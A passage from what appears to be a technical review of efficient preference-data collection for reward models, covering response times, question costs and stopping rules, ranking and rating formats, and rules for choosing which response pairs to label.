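where a choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Suppose people always prefer the first response in both of two pairs, but take 2 seconds over one pair and 4 seconds over the other. Their choices can't distinguish the two pairs. According to the formula, the faster preference is twice as strong.

Decision times could add substantial information about lopsided pairs. If the threshold and non-decision time are known, an answer and its decision time together carry about 2.3 times as much Fisher information about the margin as the answer alone when the margin is 2.4, and about 34 times as much when it is 6. For an exact tie, the decision time adds nothing. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that for reward models that are linear in their features, the error from training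 on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows only polynomially.

These results depend on decision time, but a developer's software records the total time, including reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, whereas for language it may depend on the text. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, an extra 50 words take 12.5 seconds. In the earlier example, a near tie took only about 3 seconds longer to decide than a pair with a margin of 2.4, so a modest difference in length could easily obscure the difference in decision time. Annotators also work at different speeds, get tired and are interrupted.

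Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to deal with this by using only the order of the response times. They group similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward model to predict the choices and to give larger margins to the faster comparisons in each group. Grouping by annotator avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's, and one very long pause can only move a comparison to the bottom of its group. If a group has just one comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so a developer can mix in data without response times.

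In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the data. But it performed poorly with the real response times in MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also had to say how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these extra tasks obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

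Agreement between annotators worked much better. MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, and the researchers used the level of agreement as a sign of how strong the preference was. The resulting reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and could match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. This is useful to a developer who already pays for several judgments of each pair, but it isn't a good reason to start collecting them, because four judgments cost four times as much as one and save only 30% of the pairs. The annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear added just 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

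Response times might also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer response A, with a margin of 1, and 30% strongly prefer response B, with a margin of 4. A wins about 52% of comparisons, even though the average margin favours B by 0.5. Response times would show that B's supporters have stronger preferences, because they decide about twice as fast. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

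The proof assumes that all annotators share the same decision threshold, which seems optimistic. A cautious person with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty person with a weak one, and with one anonymous answer from each there's no way to tell them apart. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, but not on text. They say that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although MultiPref evidently does. Recording them takes almost no effort, so developers should probably do it. For now, the times are more useful for estimating how much time and effort comparisons take than for training.

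### The best pair per answer and per second

The calculation below compares the information in an answer with the time it takes. It combines Li and colleagues' drift-diffusion formulas with the Fisher information of an answer, and it does not appear in their paper. It assumes that a developer wants to learn one weight that all pairs share, uses only the choices, and can find pairs with any margin. Near ties take 10 seconds on average, and the last two columns give each pair's information as a percentage of the best possible.

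| Margin | Chance of picking the higher-scoring response | Average decision time | Information per answer | Information per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 10.0 seconds | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 seconds | 45% | 32% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 6.9 seconds | 100% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 6.0 seconds | 93% | 100% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds | 20% | 40% |

Pairs with a margin of 2.4 give the most information per answer. Because clearer choices are faster, the most information per second of decision time comes from pairs where annotators pick the higher-scoring response about 95% of the time. A developer who ignored decision time and kept using pairs with a margin of 2.4 would still get 94% of the maximum information per second.

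Reading time makes the difference smaller still. If annotators need 10 seconds to read each pair, the best pair is one with 93% agreement on the higher-scoring response. If they need a minute, it's back to about 92%. Annotators usually need at least a minute to read two substantial responses, so for a developer who wants the most information per hour, the length of the responses matters more than how long annotators hesitate. If two pairs provide the same information but one is twice as long, choosing between them is much easier than any choice in the table. However, selecting pairs by information per second could fill the dataset with short responses.

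The answer changes if the developer wants to estimate one pair's margin using only answers about that pair. The information in each answer is then p(1 − p), which is highest for a tie. Near ties take longer to answer, but the extra information outweighs the extra time. To estimate a margin near 0 with a standard error of 0.5, the developer needs about 16 answers, or 160 seconds of decision time. For a margin near 3, the same precision takes about 89 answers and almost 9 minutes.

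Whether near ties are worth the time depends on what the developer wants to learn. A developer who wants to know how much annotators care about politeness in general should mostly ask about pairs with a fairly clear winner. But if the goal is to decide which of two specific responses is better, and by how much, each answer is most informative when the two are close. A reward model mostly has to learn weights that apply to many pairs, which is another reason not to spend its whole labelling budget on near ties.

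### Subtracting the cost of a question

Bıyık and colleagues offer a more general way to account for time and effort. They started from the flaw in the volume removal rule, which gives its top score to a question with two identical options.

The flaw comes from how the rule scores questions. The robot starts with a weight on each hypothesis about what the person wants. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis, and the rule favours questions that are expected to remove the most total weight. When the two options are identical, each answer has a 50% chance under every hypothesis, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half of the total weight, which is the most that a two-way question can be expected to remove. But when the robot rescales the weights to add up to one, they are exactly what they were before the question.

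Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the highest-scoring question, which usually got stuck on a good question before it found the useless one that scored highest.

Information gain avoids the flaw, but it still treats an easy question and a slow, irritating one as equally expensive if they teach the same amount. Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest value of

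information gain − c(Q)

where c(Q) is the cost of question Q. The cost could include the time the person needs, how many similar questions the person has already answered, or how hard the question is to understand. The same formula also says when to stop. If even the best remaining question has a negative value, the robot should stop asking.

They prove that this stopping rule is optimal. Asking a question with a value of zero or more can't lower the expected total. If even the best question has a negative value, asking several can't make the total positive, because information gain has diminishing returns. A list of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the robot asked it now, so ten questions are together worth at most ten times the best question's negative value.

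The argument works for a list of questions that the robot fixes in advance, but the robot actually chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that a person prefers speed to caution. It can keep asking similar questions, and each answer has an independent 90% chance of matching the true preference. The time and effort for each question count as 0.12 bits. The first question has an expected gain of 0.115 bits, so under the rule the robot would not ask it. But the first answer has a 14% chance of being a surprise, which would lower the robot's confidence to 68% and make a second question worth 0.47 bits. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, has an expected value of about +0.04 bits after subtracting time and effort, so the rule makes the robot stop too early.

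The loss in this example is small, but a developer who is fairly sure that a reward model is right on some topic faces the same choice. It can be worth collecting a few more comparisons on that topic, even if they probably won't reveal anything new, because an unexpected answer would show where to collect the next batch.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule only with simulated people. They gave each question a penalty, which was lower when the options differed mainly in one feature. This fits Shubatt and Yang's later finding that trade-offs are hard. To set the overall size of the penalty, they simulated 100 people, found the point at which each robot's learning had levelled off, and chose a penalty that would make it stop there. With 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the best point. This shows that a well-chosen penalty can produce sensible stopping, but not how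 to choose one, because the researchers based it on when they wanted the robot to stop rather than on what a person's time was worth.

The user studies compared information gain with volume removal, without the cost term. Fifteen people took part in studies with a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 took part with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced which question. People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of these two studies, they compared the behaviour each method had learned and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain.

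These are small studies, but the results are consistent and the participants didn't know which method they were judging. The main limitation is that the studies compare information gain with volume removal, which is known to produce questions that are impossible to answer. In the simulations, which also included a random baseline, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The studies also fixed the number of questions and didn't report how long people took, so they don't show how much time easier questions save.

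### Putting a price on a bit

To subtract annotation time or expense from information gain, a developer has to express both in the same unit. Information is measured in bits and annotation in minutes or dollars, and no market price exists to convert between them. A developer can instead divide the information by the time or money spent. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose the question with the highest expected information per second of annotation time. They timed real people to estimate how long different kinds of question take, then ran simulations in which the system learned to classify words as positive or negative. Choosing by information per second, with rankings and other richer questions available, cut annotation time by more than 57% compared with choosing informative words and asking only for labels.

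Dividing needs no exchange rate, but it can rank questions differently from subtracting. Here are two invented questions, with annotators paid $50 an hour.

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.2 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Time | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Gain per minute | 0.20 bits | 0.125 bits |
| Gain minus cost, if a bit is worth $10 | 0.12 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Gain minus cost, if a bit is worth $5 | 0.03 bits | −0.17 bits |

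Dividing information by cost ranks the short question higher, whatever a bit is worth. Subtracting cost from the value of the information ranks the long question higher if a bit is worth $10, but at $5 the long question isn't worth asking.

The better rule depends on whether time or the number of questions is the tighter limit. If the developer has one hour of an annotator's time and plenty of short questions, 60 short questions could provide up to 12 bits, while 15 long ones could provide up to 7.5. Dividing information by time correctly favors the short questions. If the developer has plenty of time but can ask only 20 questions, perhaps because an expert will agree to no more, long questions could provide up to 10 bits and short ones only up to 4. Division would still favor the short questions, but subtracting a penalty for time would favor the long ones if the penalty per minute is small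 enough. These totals are upper limits because later answers partly repeat information from earlier ones.

The two rules agree if the developer sets the value of a minute correctly. In the one-hour example, each minute could go to a short question that yields 0.2 bits, so a minute is worth 0.2 bits. Subtracting that amount for each minute spent gives the short question a net value of zero and the long one a net value of −0.3 bits. With a mixed pool of questions, a developer can rank them by information per minute and work down the list until the time runs out. The rate of the last question asked is then a reasonable value for a minute, at least until new answers change the estimates.

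Either rule can go wrong if the developer leaves out part of the time. Suppose that opening the task and reading the instructions adds two minutes to each question. The short question now yields 0.067 bits a minute and the long one 0.083, so the long one becomes the better choice. In this example, any overhead of more than one minute is enough to reverse the order. Developers who pay a flat price per comparison also can't tell from the price that some comparisons take four times as long as others. Annotators get no extra pay for the longer ones, and they may respond by rushing.

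### Unreliable answers and unequal costs

Subtracting time or effort from the information a comparison provides, or dividing the information by it, still relies on a model of how people answer. The usual model assumes that bigger differences between options always make a choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that very different options can also be hard to judge, because they have no shared basis for comparison.

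They represent the person's ideal option and the available options as points in a space, and assume that the person prefers whichever option is closer to the ideal. The new part is that the noise in the person's judgment grows with distance. If A and B are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal, the chance of picking the first option is a logistic function of

(B − A) / (σ√(A² + B²))

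where σ sets the overall level of noise. With σ at 0.1 and squared distances of 1 and 2, the person picks the closer option 99% of the time. With squared distances of 101 and 102, the difference is the same, but the figure falls to 52%. In other words, people can reliably choose between two good answers but not between two terrible ones, even if one of the terrible answers is better by the same amount.

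Info-Synth uses this model to work out an ideal question. Its two options lie on opposite sides of the current best guess about what the person wants, along the direction where that guess is most uncertain, and a moderate distance apart. If the system can't create those exact options, it looks for a similar pair among the available ones.

Moderately different pairs are also more informative under the Bradley–Terry model, but for a different reason. It predicts that everyone will give the same answer about very different responses, whereas under Nadagouda and colleagues' model those answers can be close to random. A developer could test which is true by checking whether several annotators agree on a sample of very different pairs.

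Nadagouda and colleagues didn't run that test. They tried the method on synthetic data, on one person's preferences among summaries of Reddit posts, and on tuning a simulated robot. On the summaries, it was about as accurate as a method that scored every available pair, and it chose its questions faster. That saves computing time, but it doesn't show that the new model describes people better or saves them time.

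Costs can also differ between the things a developer compares. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, study how to find the best of several language models from head-to-head comparisons, or duels, when some models cost more to run than others. The cost of a duel is the sum of the two models' known costs. They assume that one model beats each of the others more than half the time, so a developer can rule out a model once any one rival reliably beats it.

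There is a provable lower limit on the expected cost of finding the winner with a given level of confidence. For each losing model, the limit depends on the opponent that provides the most evidence per unit of cost. Suppose model M costs 1 unit to run. It loses 70% of its duels against a strong model that costs 10 units, and 60% against a mediocre model that costs 1 unit. A duel with the strong model provides about four times as much evidence that M isn't the best, but costs 5.5 times as much (11 units instead of 2), so the mediocre model is the better opponent.

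Gharat and colleagues' algorithm estimates these rates as it runs and stops once the evidence for one model is strong enough. Unlike with Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, the developer sets the required confidence and then minimises the cost, without having to decide how much information is worth. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of two models, the algorithm consistently cost less than a version that ignored differences in price. As the allowed chance of error approaches zero, its cost approaches the theoretical minimum.

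Their costs cover running the models but not the time of the people who judge the duels, which is often the larger expense. In the example, suppose that each judgment adds 50 units of cost for the annotator's time. The duel with the strong model then costs 61 units and the duel with the mediocre one costs 52, so the strong model provides about 3.5 times as much evidence per unit of cost. When human time makes up most of the cost, it makes sense to use the more expensive model to get a clearer answer.

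## Choosing the form of the question

Reading the two responses is most of an annotator's work in a comparison. Naming a winner records little of what the annotator now knows, so a developer could ask for more. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web, annotators read answers with their references and rated how trustworthy those references were as part of a single comparison.

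| Form | What the answer adds to a comparison | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of several outputs | An order for every pair in the set | Reading more outputs and keeping them in mind |
| Rating of each output | How good each one is, and so the size of the margin | Using a scale consistently |
| Correct answer | The right content, even if both outputs are wrong | Research and writing |
| Demonstration | A complete example of the behaviour the person wants | Doing the whole task |
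| Features that mattered | The reason for the choice | A short explanation |
| Easier of two pairs | Which pair probably has the larger margin | Reading a second pair |

A developer can put these forms on one scale by treating every answer as a choice from a set of options, where higher-scoring options are more likely to be chosen. A comparison is a choice between two outputs, and a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this idea to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The developer can then calculate information gain the same way for each form, but each needs its own estimate of how noisy the answers are.

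### Ranking four outputs

A ranking of outputs A, B, C and D implies a winner for each of the six pairs, but it doesn't contain six independent judgments. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Six independent answers could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those match a ranking.

The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two outputs. It treats a ranking of four outputs as a series of picks: the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each pick, an output's chance of being picked is its e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the outputs still available.

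Suppose the developer's current guess gives all four outputs the same score, and the features of every pair differ by the same amount. If one comparison provides 1 unit of Fisher information, the three picks provide 1.5, 1.33 and 1 units, so the full ranking provides as much information as 3.83 comparisons. A developer who trained on the six implied pairs as separate judgments would overstate the evidence by 57%.

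Suppose an annotator takes 30 seconds to read an output and 10 seconds to make each decision. One comparison then takes 70 seconds, so the ranking breaks even at 3.83 times that, or about 268 seconds. Reading four outputs takes 120 seconds and sorting them takes at most five pairwise decisions, so the ranking should take no more than 170 seconds.

| Task | Time | Information | Information per minute |
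|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 70 seconds | 1 | 0.86 |
| Picking only the best of four | 150 seconds | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Ranking all four | 170 seconds | 3.83 | 1.35 |
| Ranking all four, rereading both outputs before each decision | 350 seconds | 3.83 | 0.66 |

The ranking does well because the annotator reads each output once and uses it in several decisions. Picking only the best output is the worst option in the table because the annotator still has to read every output but skips the decisions that provide most of the information.

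With 10-second decisions, single comparisons are better than a ranking if an output takes less than about 3 seconds to read, as some images do. They are also better if the annotator has to keep rereading, which is more likely with longer outputs. The value of a ranking also depends on the outputs. If the four outputs lie one point apart along a single feature, the ranking is worth about 3.3 times as much as the most informative pair among them, and the break-even time falls to 228 seconds. A ranking also covers only one prompt, while single comparisons would cover two or three in the same time.

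In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2025) work out which small sets of outputs an annotator should rank. They extend the D-optimal design used in Dope to cases with far more outputs than anyone could rank at once. A question with 100 answers has 161,700 possible sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, therefore checks a random sample of sets at each step and shifts the design towards the best one in the sample.

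Thekumparampil and colleagues first simulated rankings on three question-answering datasets, with budgets of 100 to 1,000 rankings. DopeWolfe led to fewer pairs in the wrong order than random selection or two clustering methods. It also beat random selection on existing rankings of 100 answers from two of the datasets, when the researchers treated those rankings as free of noise. Larger sets gave better results, even though the researchers' theoretical limit on the error gets looser as the sets grow. But they measured the budget in rankings rather than minutes, so ranking ten answers used as much of the budget as comparing two. Their results can therefore help a developer decide which outputs to put in a set, but not how large to make it.

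### Measuring how strong a preference is

A single comparison shows which output an annotator prefers, while two ratings also show by how much. If one annotator rates both outputs with bell-shaped errors, the ratings provide more information about the margin of a near tie than one comparison does when each rating's error has a standard deviation below about 1.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. At a margin of 2.4 points, this limit rises to 2.6 because the winner is easy to predict but the exact size of the gap isn't.

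People use rating scales differently, so one annotator's 6 may be another's 8. If the same annotator rates both outputs, generous scoring does little harm because it cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. Graded comparisons, with answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", have the same advantage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which they outperformed plain comparisons. But such grades added almost nothing in the MultiPref data from the previous section.

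*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a 2024 workshop) proposes a different way to learn how strong a preference is. In its distinguishability query, a person sees two pairs, says which is easier to judge, and then picks a winner only in that pair. The easier pair probably has the stronger preference, and the person never has to judge the harder one. That could avoid many unhelpful questions. In *DAPPER* (2025), people couldn't tell the two robot behaviours apart in about 60% of the most similar pairs, but they always could once the difference was large enough.

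Feng and colleagues report faster learning than with earlier methods on tasks where robots move or manipulate objects. The benefit is less certain for text. At 30 seconds per output and 10 per decision, a distinguishability query takes 140 seconds, the same as two ordinary comparisons. Both give the developer two answers with two options each, so the distinguishability query is better only if the information it provides is more useful. The annotator may also have to attempt both comparisons to tell which is easier, which would remove some of the saving in effort.

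An indifference adjustment measures how much of one attribute a person would trade for another. For example, instead of choosing between a cheap, slow product and an expensive, fast one, the person says how much the price would have to change to make them equally attractive. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) tests a system that mixes these adjustments with pairwise choices while it searches for the design a person would like best. At each step, the system evaluates a new design, requests a choice or requests an adjustment, depending on which has the highest expected benefit per unit of cost. The cost is 5 units for an evaluation, 1 for a choice and 1.15 for an adjustment. The last figure is based on an experiment in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for choices.

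Burnat used simulated users, with five runs on each problem. On the two harder problems, QUIVER's recommendations fell short of the best possible design by an average of 2.14 and 2.82 points, compared with 2.24 and 3.90 for versions that asked only for choices. On the second problem, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.4 points for QUIVER and 1.5 for the choice-only version, so the difference could be due to chance.

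It's also doubtful that mixing question forms explains QUIVER's advantage. The version that asked only for adjustments had exactly the same average results as the choice-only version on both problems. QUIVER asked just 36 questions and spent about 92% of its budget on evaluations, while the single-form versions asked at least 347, so its advantage may come from asking fewer questions. QUIVER did sensibly ask for fewer adjustments when they used more of the budget. On an easy problem, adjustments fell from 23% of questions when each used as much of the budget as a choice to 10% when each used three times as much.

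Burnat suggests that richer questions could also reduce annotation budgets for language models. This is extrapolation, since the tests involved no language models or human annotators. An adjustment is also hard to define for text, because there is no unit for measuring how much politeness would make up for a factual error.

### Correct answers and demonstrations

If both responses give the wrong name for the president of South Africa, comparing them can only show which wrong answer annotators prefer. An annotator could write the right name instead, but finding and writing a correct answer usually takes longer than choosing between two responses.

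Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between labels and preferences. In their setting, two AI models each predict a value for every item. An annotator can either say which prediction is closer to the truth or, at a higher price, give the true value, which also shows which prediction is closer. The aim is to estimate a statistic for the whole dataset as precisely as possible.

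Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), starts with a small batch of correct labels and uses it to estimate how much each kind of answer would reduce the statistic's variance. It then gives every other item a probability of receiving a correct label, a preference or neither. In the simplest version, which treats all items alike, some of the budget should go to preferences whenever

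price of a correct label / price of a preference > information from a correct label / information from a preference

Information here means what the answer adds to the AI predictions. If a correct label adds five times as much information as a preference, preferences are worth including once a correct label costs more than five times as much as a preference.

Preferences can't entirely replace correct labels. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of correct labels approaches zero, provided that the labels contain relevant information the preferences lack. For example, if both AI models give scores that are too high, knowing which is closer to the correct score doesn't reveal how far off either is.

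The researchers tested PCAL on a dataset of 5,512 online requests, estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". They treated the average of five people's politeness scores as the correct label. Over 100 runs, PCAL produced narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on correct labels, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researchers calculated error-free preferences from the human scores instead of asking people for them, and assumed that a correct label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. Those ratios seem too high for this task, because an annotator more or less has to work out a request's true politeness score to say whether 12 or 15 is closer to it.

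A demonstration shows the whole behaviour instead of a single value. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, combine demonstrations with questions to teach robots, and argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but questions are more useful afterwards because the robot can aim them at whatever the demonstration left unclear. They prove that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. The proof holds for one question. For a series, it assumes the robot chooses the best series, which choosing one question at a time doesn't guarantee. The result concerns only the order, so a demonstration may still not be worth collecting.

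In simulations of three tasks, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot as much as 20, 30 or 35 questions alone, depending on the task. So a demonstration saves time if it takes less time than 10 to 25 questions. On the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one. Whether the demonstration came before or after the questions mattered much less than having one at all. In separate simulations with one demonstration and up to 15 questions, demonstrating first was consistently better, but only slightly.

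Fifteen people also taught a physical robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They preferred the mixed method and thought it trained the robot better. Many had struggled to steer the arm, which made their demonstrations poor. They didn't find the mixed method significantly easier, though, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. Bıyık and colleagues had no one teach the arm with questions alone, so the study supports adding questions to demonstrations but can't show whether the demonstrations are worth people's time. Language model developers usually follow the recommended order already, since they fine-tune on written answers before collecting comparisons.

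### Asking for the reason

An ordinary comparison doesn't record why someone prefers one option. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also asks people which features mattered, and assumes that any feature they leave out was irrelevant. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour, the preference should hold even if the two mushrooms swapped weights, so the method adds the swapped pair to the training data. When two mushrooms differ on six features and only one matters, a single answer produces 31 extra pairs. However, an annotator who forgets to mention a feature that mattered can add many false pairs in the same way.

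The study had 36 participants in three groups of 12, and each person answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms. Another also judged them feature by feature, and took significantly longer. The third group, which also described which features mattered, did not take significantly longer than the comparison-only group. This is odd because the third group had more to do, but with groups this small it could easily be chance.

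The reward models trained with descriptions needed fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. But the participants were applying scoring rules the researchers had given them, so they knew exactly which features counted. Annotators who judge real responses may not know why they prefer one. Swapping features is also much harder in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can't easily swap the tone of two answers without changing anything else.

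### When to keep the pairwise comparison

A developer can apply the same test to every form by comparing its information and time with those of a single comparison, and using it only if the information increases by a larger factor than the time. The full ranking in the earlier example passes because it gives 3.8 times the information and takes 2.4 times as long. Picking the best of four fails because it gives 1.5 times the information and takes 2.1 times as long. If the information is hard to calculate, the developer can collect answers in each form for the same number of annotator hours, train a reward model on each set of answers, and check which model best predicts a new set of comparisons. A system can also choose the form separately for each question, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' did, but it should allow for the chance that annotators skip demanding questions.

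Pairwise comparisons are usually still the right form when annotators can recognise a good response but would struggle to write one, and when the responses are too long to keep more than two in mind. Much open-ended writing meets both conditions. For several shorter responses to the same prompt, a full ranking is probably better. For factual questions, developers should spend some of the budget on collecting correct answers, especially on topics where both responses are often wrong. Asking annotators which features affected their choice is worth trying with any comparison, as long as the developer stores the original choice separately from any pairs generated from the explanation.

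## Choosing the prompts and response pairs to send to people

A developer collecting pairwise comparisons has to choose which prompts to use and which two responses to show for each. Researchers disagree about which pairs are best. Some favour near ties, some favour pairs with a moderate gap in quality, and others favour pairs in which one response looks much better. There is also evidence that choosing pairs at random can work just as well.

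### The selection loop

Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. Generate several candidate responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Predict each response's score and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Apply a selection rule to choose which pairs to send for judgment.
4. Collect the judgments.
5. Retrain the scoring model on the judgments so far, then move on to the next batch.

The loop is about as old as RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They also ran an ablation, testing the method without this disagreement rule. The rule had made performance worse on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out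 in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

Looking for disagreement is still sensible because, like information gain, it favours pairs on which the models' predictions conflict over pairs to which every model gives near-even odds. But it is hard to get an ensemble whose disagreements reflect real gaps in the data.

Training a whole language model several times would also cost too much, so researchers usually put a small ensemble on top of one frozen model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 small networks that each turn the frozen model's internal features into a score. The average is the predicted score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, so the networks' scores could drift apart without changing any predicted preference, and the standard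 deviation would then greatly overstate the uncertainty. To prevent this, the researchers pull the scores towards zero. They also keep each network close to its own random starting point early in training so that the networks don't all end up giving the same scores.

Cercola and colleagues train one reward model instead of an ensemble, and estimate how far the roughly 512 weights in its final layer could move before the model fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. Both shortcuts take little compute, but neither can measure uncertainty about something that the frozen features don't capture.

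### Keeping a batch varied

A rule that scores each pair separately can fill a batch with near-duplicates, as in the earlier example with accuracy and politeness. Melo and colleagues measured the effect by selecting batches from about 93,000 existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, which covered only about 14,000 different posts. When they selected by information gain alone, only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct, and the resulting preference model was no better than one trained on a random selection.

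Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

information gain + β × novelty of the prompt

Here β sets how much novelty counts. A prompt is novel if it lies far from other prompts in the language model's feature space and few of its neighbours are already in the training set. After each pick, BAL-PM updates the count of chosen neighbours, so a second post on the same topic immediately scores lower. This update takes almost no computation.

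On Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer comparisons than random selection to predict held-out human choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which the preference model had never seen in training, it needed about 68% fewer. The saving on Reddit posts stayed between 31% and 33% with base models ten and twenty times larger than the original 7-billion-parameter model.

These results deserve more weight than most in this area because people provided the labels. But Melo and colleagues didn't use their preference model to train a language model. Their pool also contained each post six or seven times on average, so a rule that avoids repeats had an unusually large advantage. A developer whose prompts are already varied would probably save less. The novelty term can also favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered across the feature space.

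### The case for small margins

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, argue for choosing pairs that are near ties. They had a Llama 3 model that had already gone through one round of DPO write eight responses to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. They calculated the margin implied by DPO for each pair, then compared choosing the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, and a random pair.

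Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked best, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same when the researchers kept one random pair per prompt and used the margins to choose among prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to a set of 15,000 small-margin pairs lowered performance.

The advantage also lasted over several rounds. With 5,000 new comparisons a round, random selection improved the model for the first one or two rounds and then performance dropped, while choosing pairs with small margins kept improving it through all three. Yang and colleagues also tried dividing a fixed number of prompts unevenly between rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, starting with few prompts and adding more each round gave the lowest win rate against GPT-4's answers, at 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for an even split and 13.5% for starting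 with many. With their reward model as the judge, the even split was slightly ahead of starting with many, so there is little reason to prefer one of those two over the other.

A pair with a small predicted margin can still have a large true margin. On the small-margin pairs, the model's predictions matched the labels only about 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% on the large-margin pairs. So the rule found pairs that the model couldn't predict reliably. Some of those pairs might be easy for a person to judge, and they would be the most useful to ask about, but others would be near ties for people too.

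The experiment can't separate these cases because another reward model supplied all the labels. That model gives the same answer to a near tie every time, whereas human annotators would split. If a developer collected one label for each of 10,000 true near ties, and 55% of annotators favoured the better response, about 5,500 labels would be right and 4,500 wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed every pair takes the same effort to judge, although some are harder.

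The case for comparing near ties is clearer when the aim is to rank a fixed set of items. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar results. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items at random in the first round, then favours the pairs whose winners are hardest to predict, and stops when no informative pairs remain.

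In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain finished after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. But each item had its own score and no features, so a comparison gave no information about other items except through the ranking. A reward model, by contrast, has to score responses nobody has compared. The simulations also involved no people or language models.

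### Moderate margins and varied pairs

For a reward model, the earlier calculations favoured pairs with a fairly clear winner and large, varied feature differences. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tested this by applying D-optimal design, including the factor p(1 − p) that Dope leaves out, to the features in a reward model's last layer.

They compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 candidate pairs. They selected 125 to 1,000 of these for labelling, then checked how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt and how good its top choice was.

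Two versions of D-optimal design did best and gave the most stable results over five runs. One used only the current batch, and the other also used earlier comparisons. The other methods included choosing pairs with the smallest predicted margins, choosing pairs with the largest, and choosing only for varied features. In a simpler two-dimensional example, the small-margin rule kept comparing points with nearly equal scores, while the large-margin rule compared the same extreme points with many others. D-optimal design spread its pairs out and often compared several points with a common one, which helps put their scores on the same scale.

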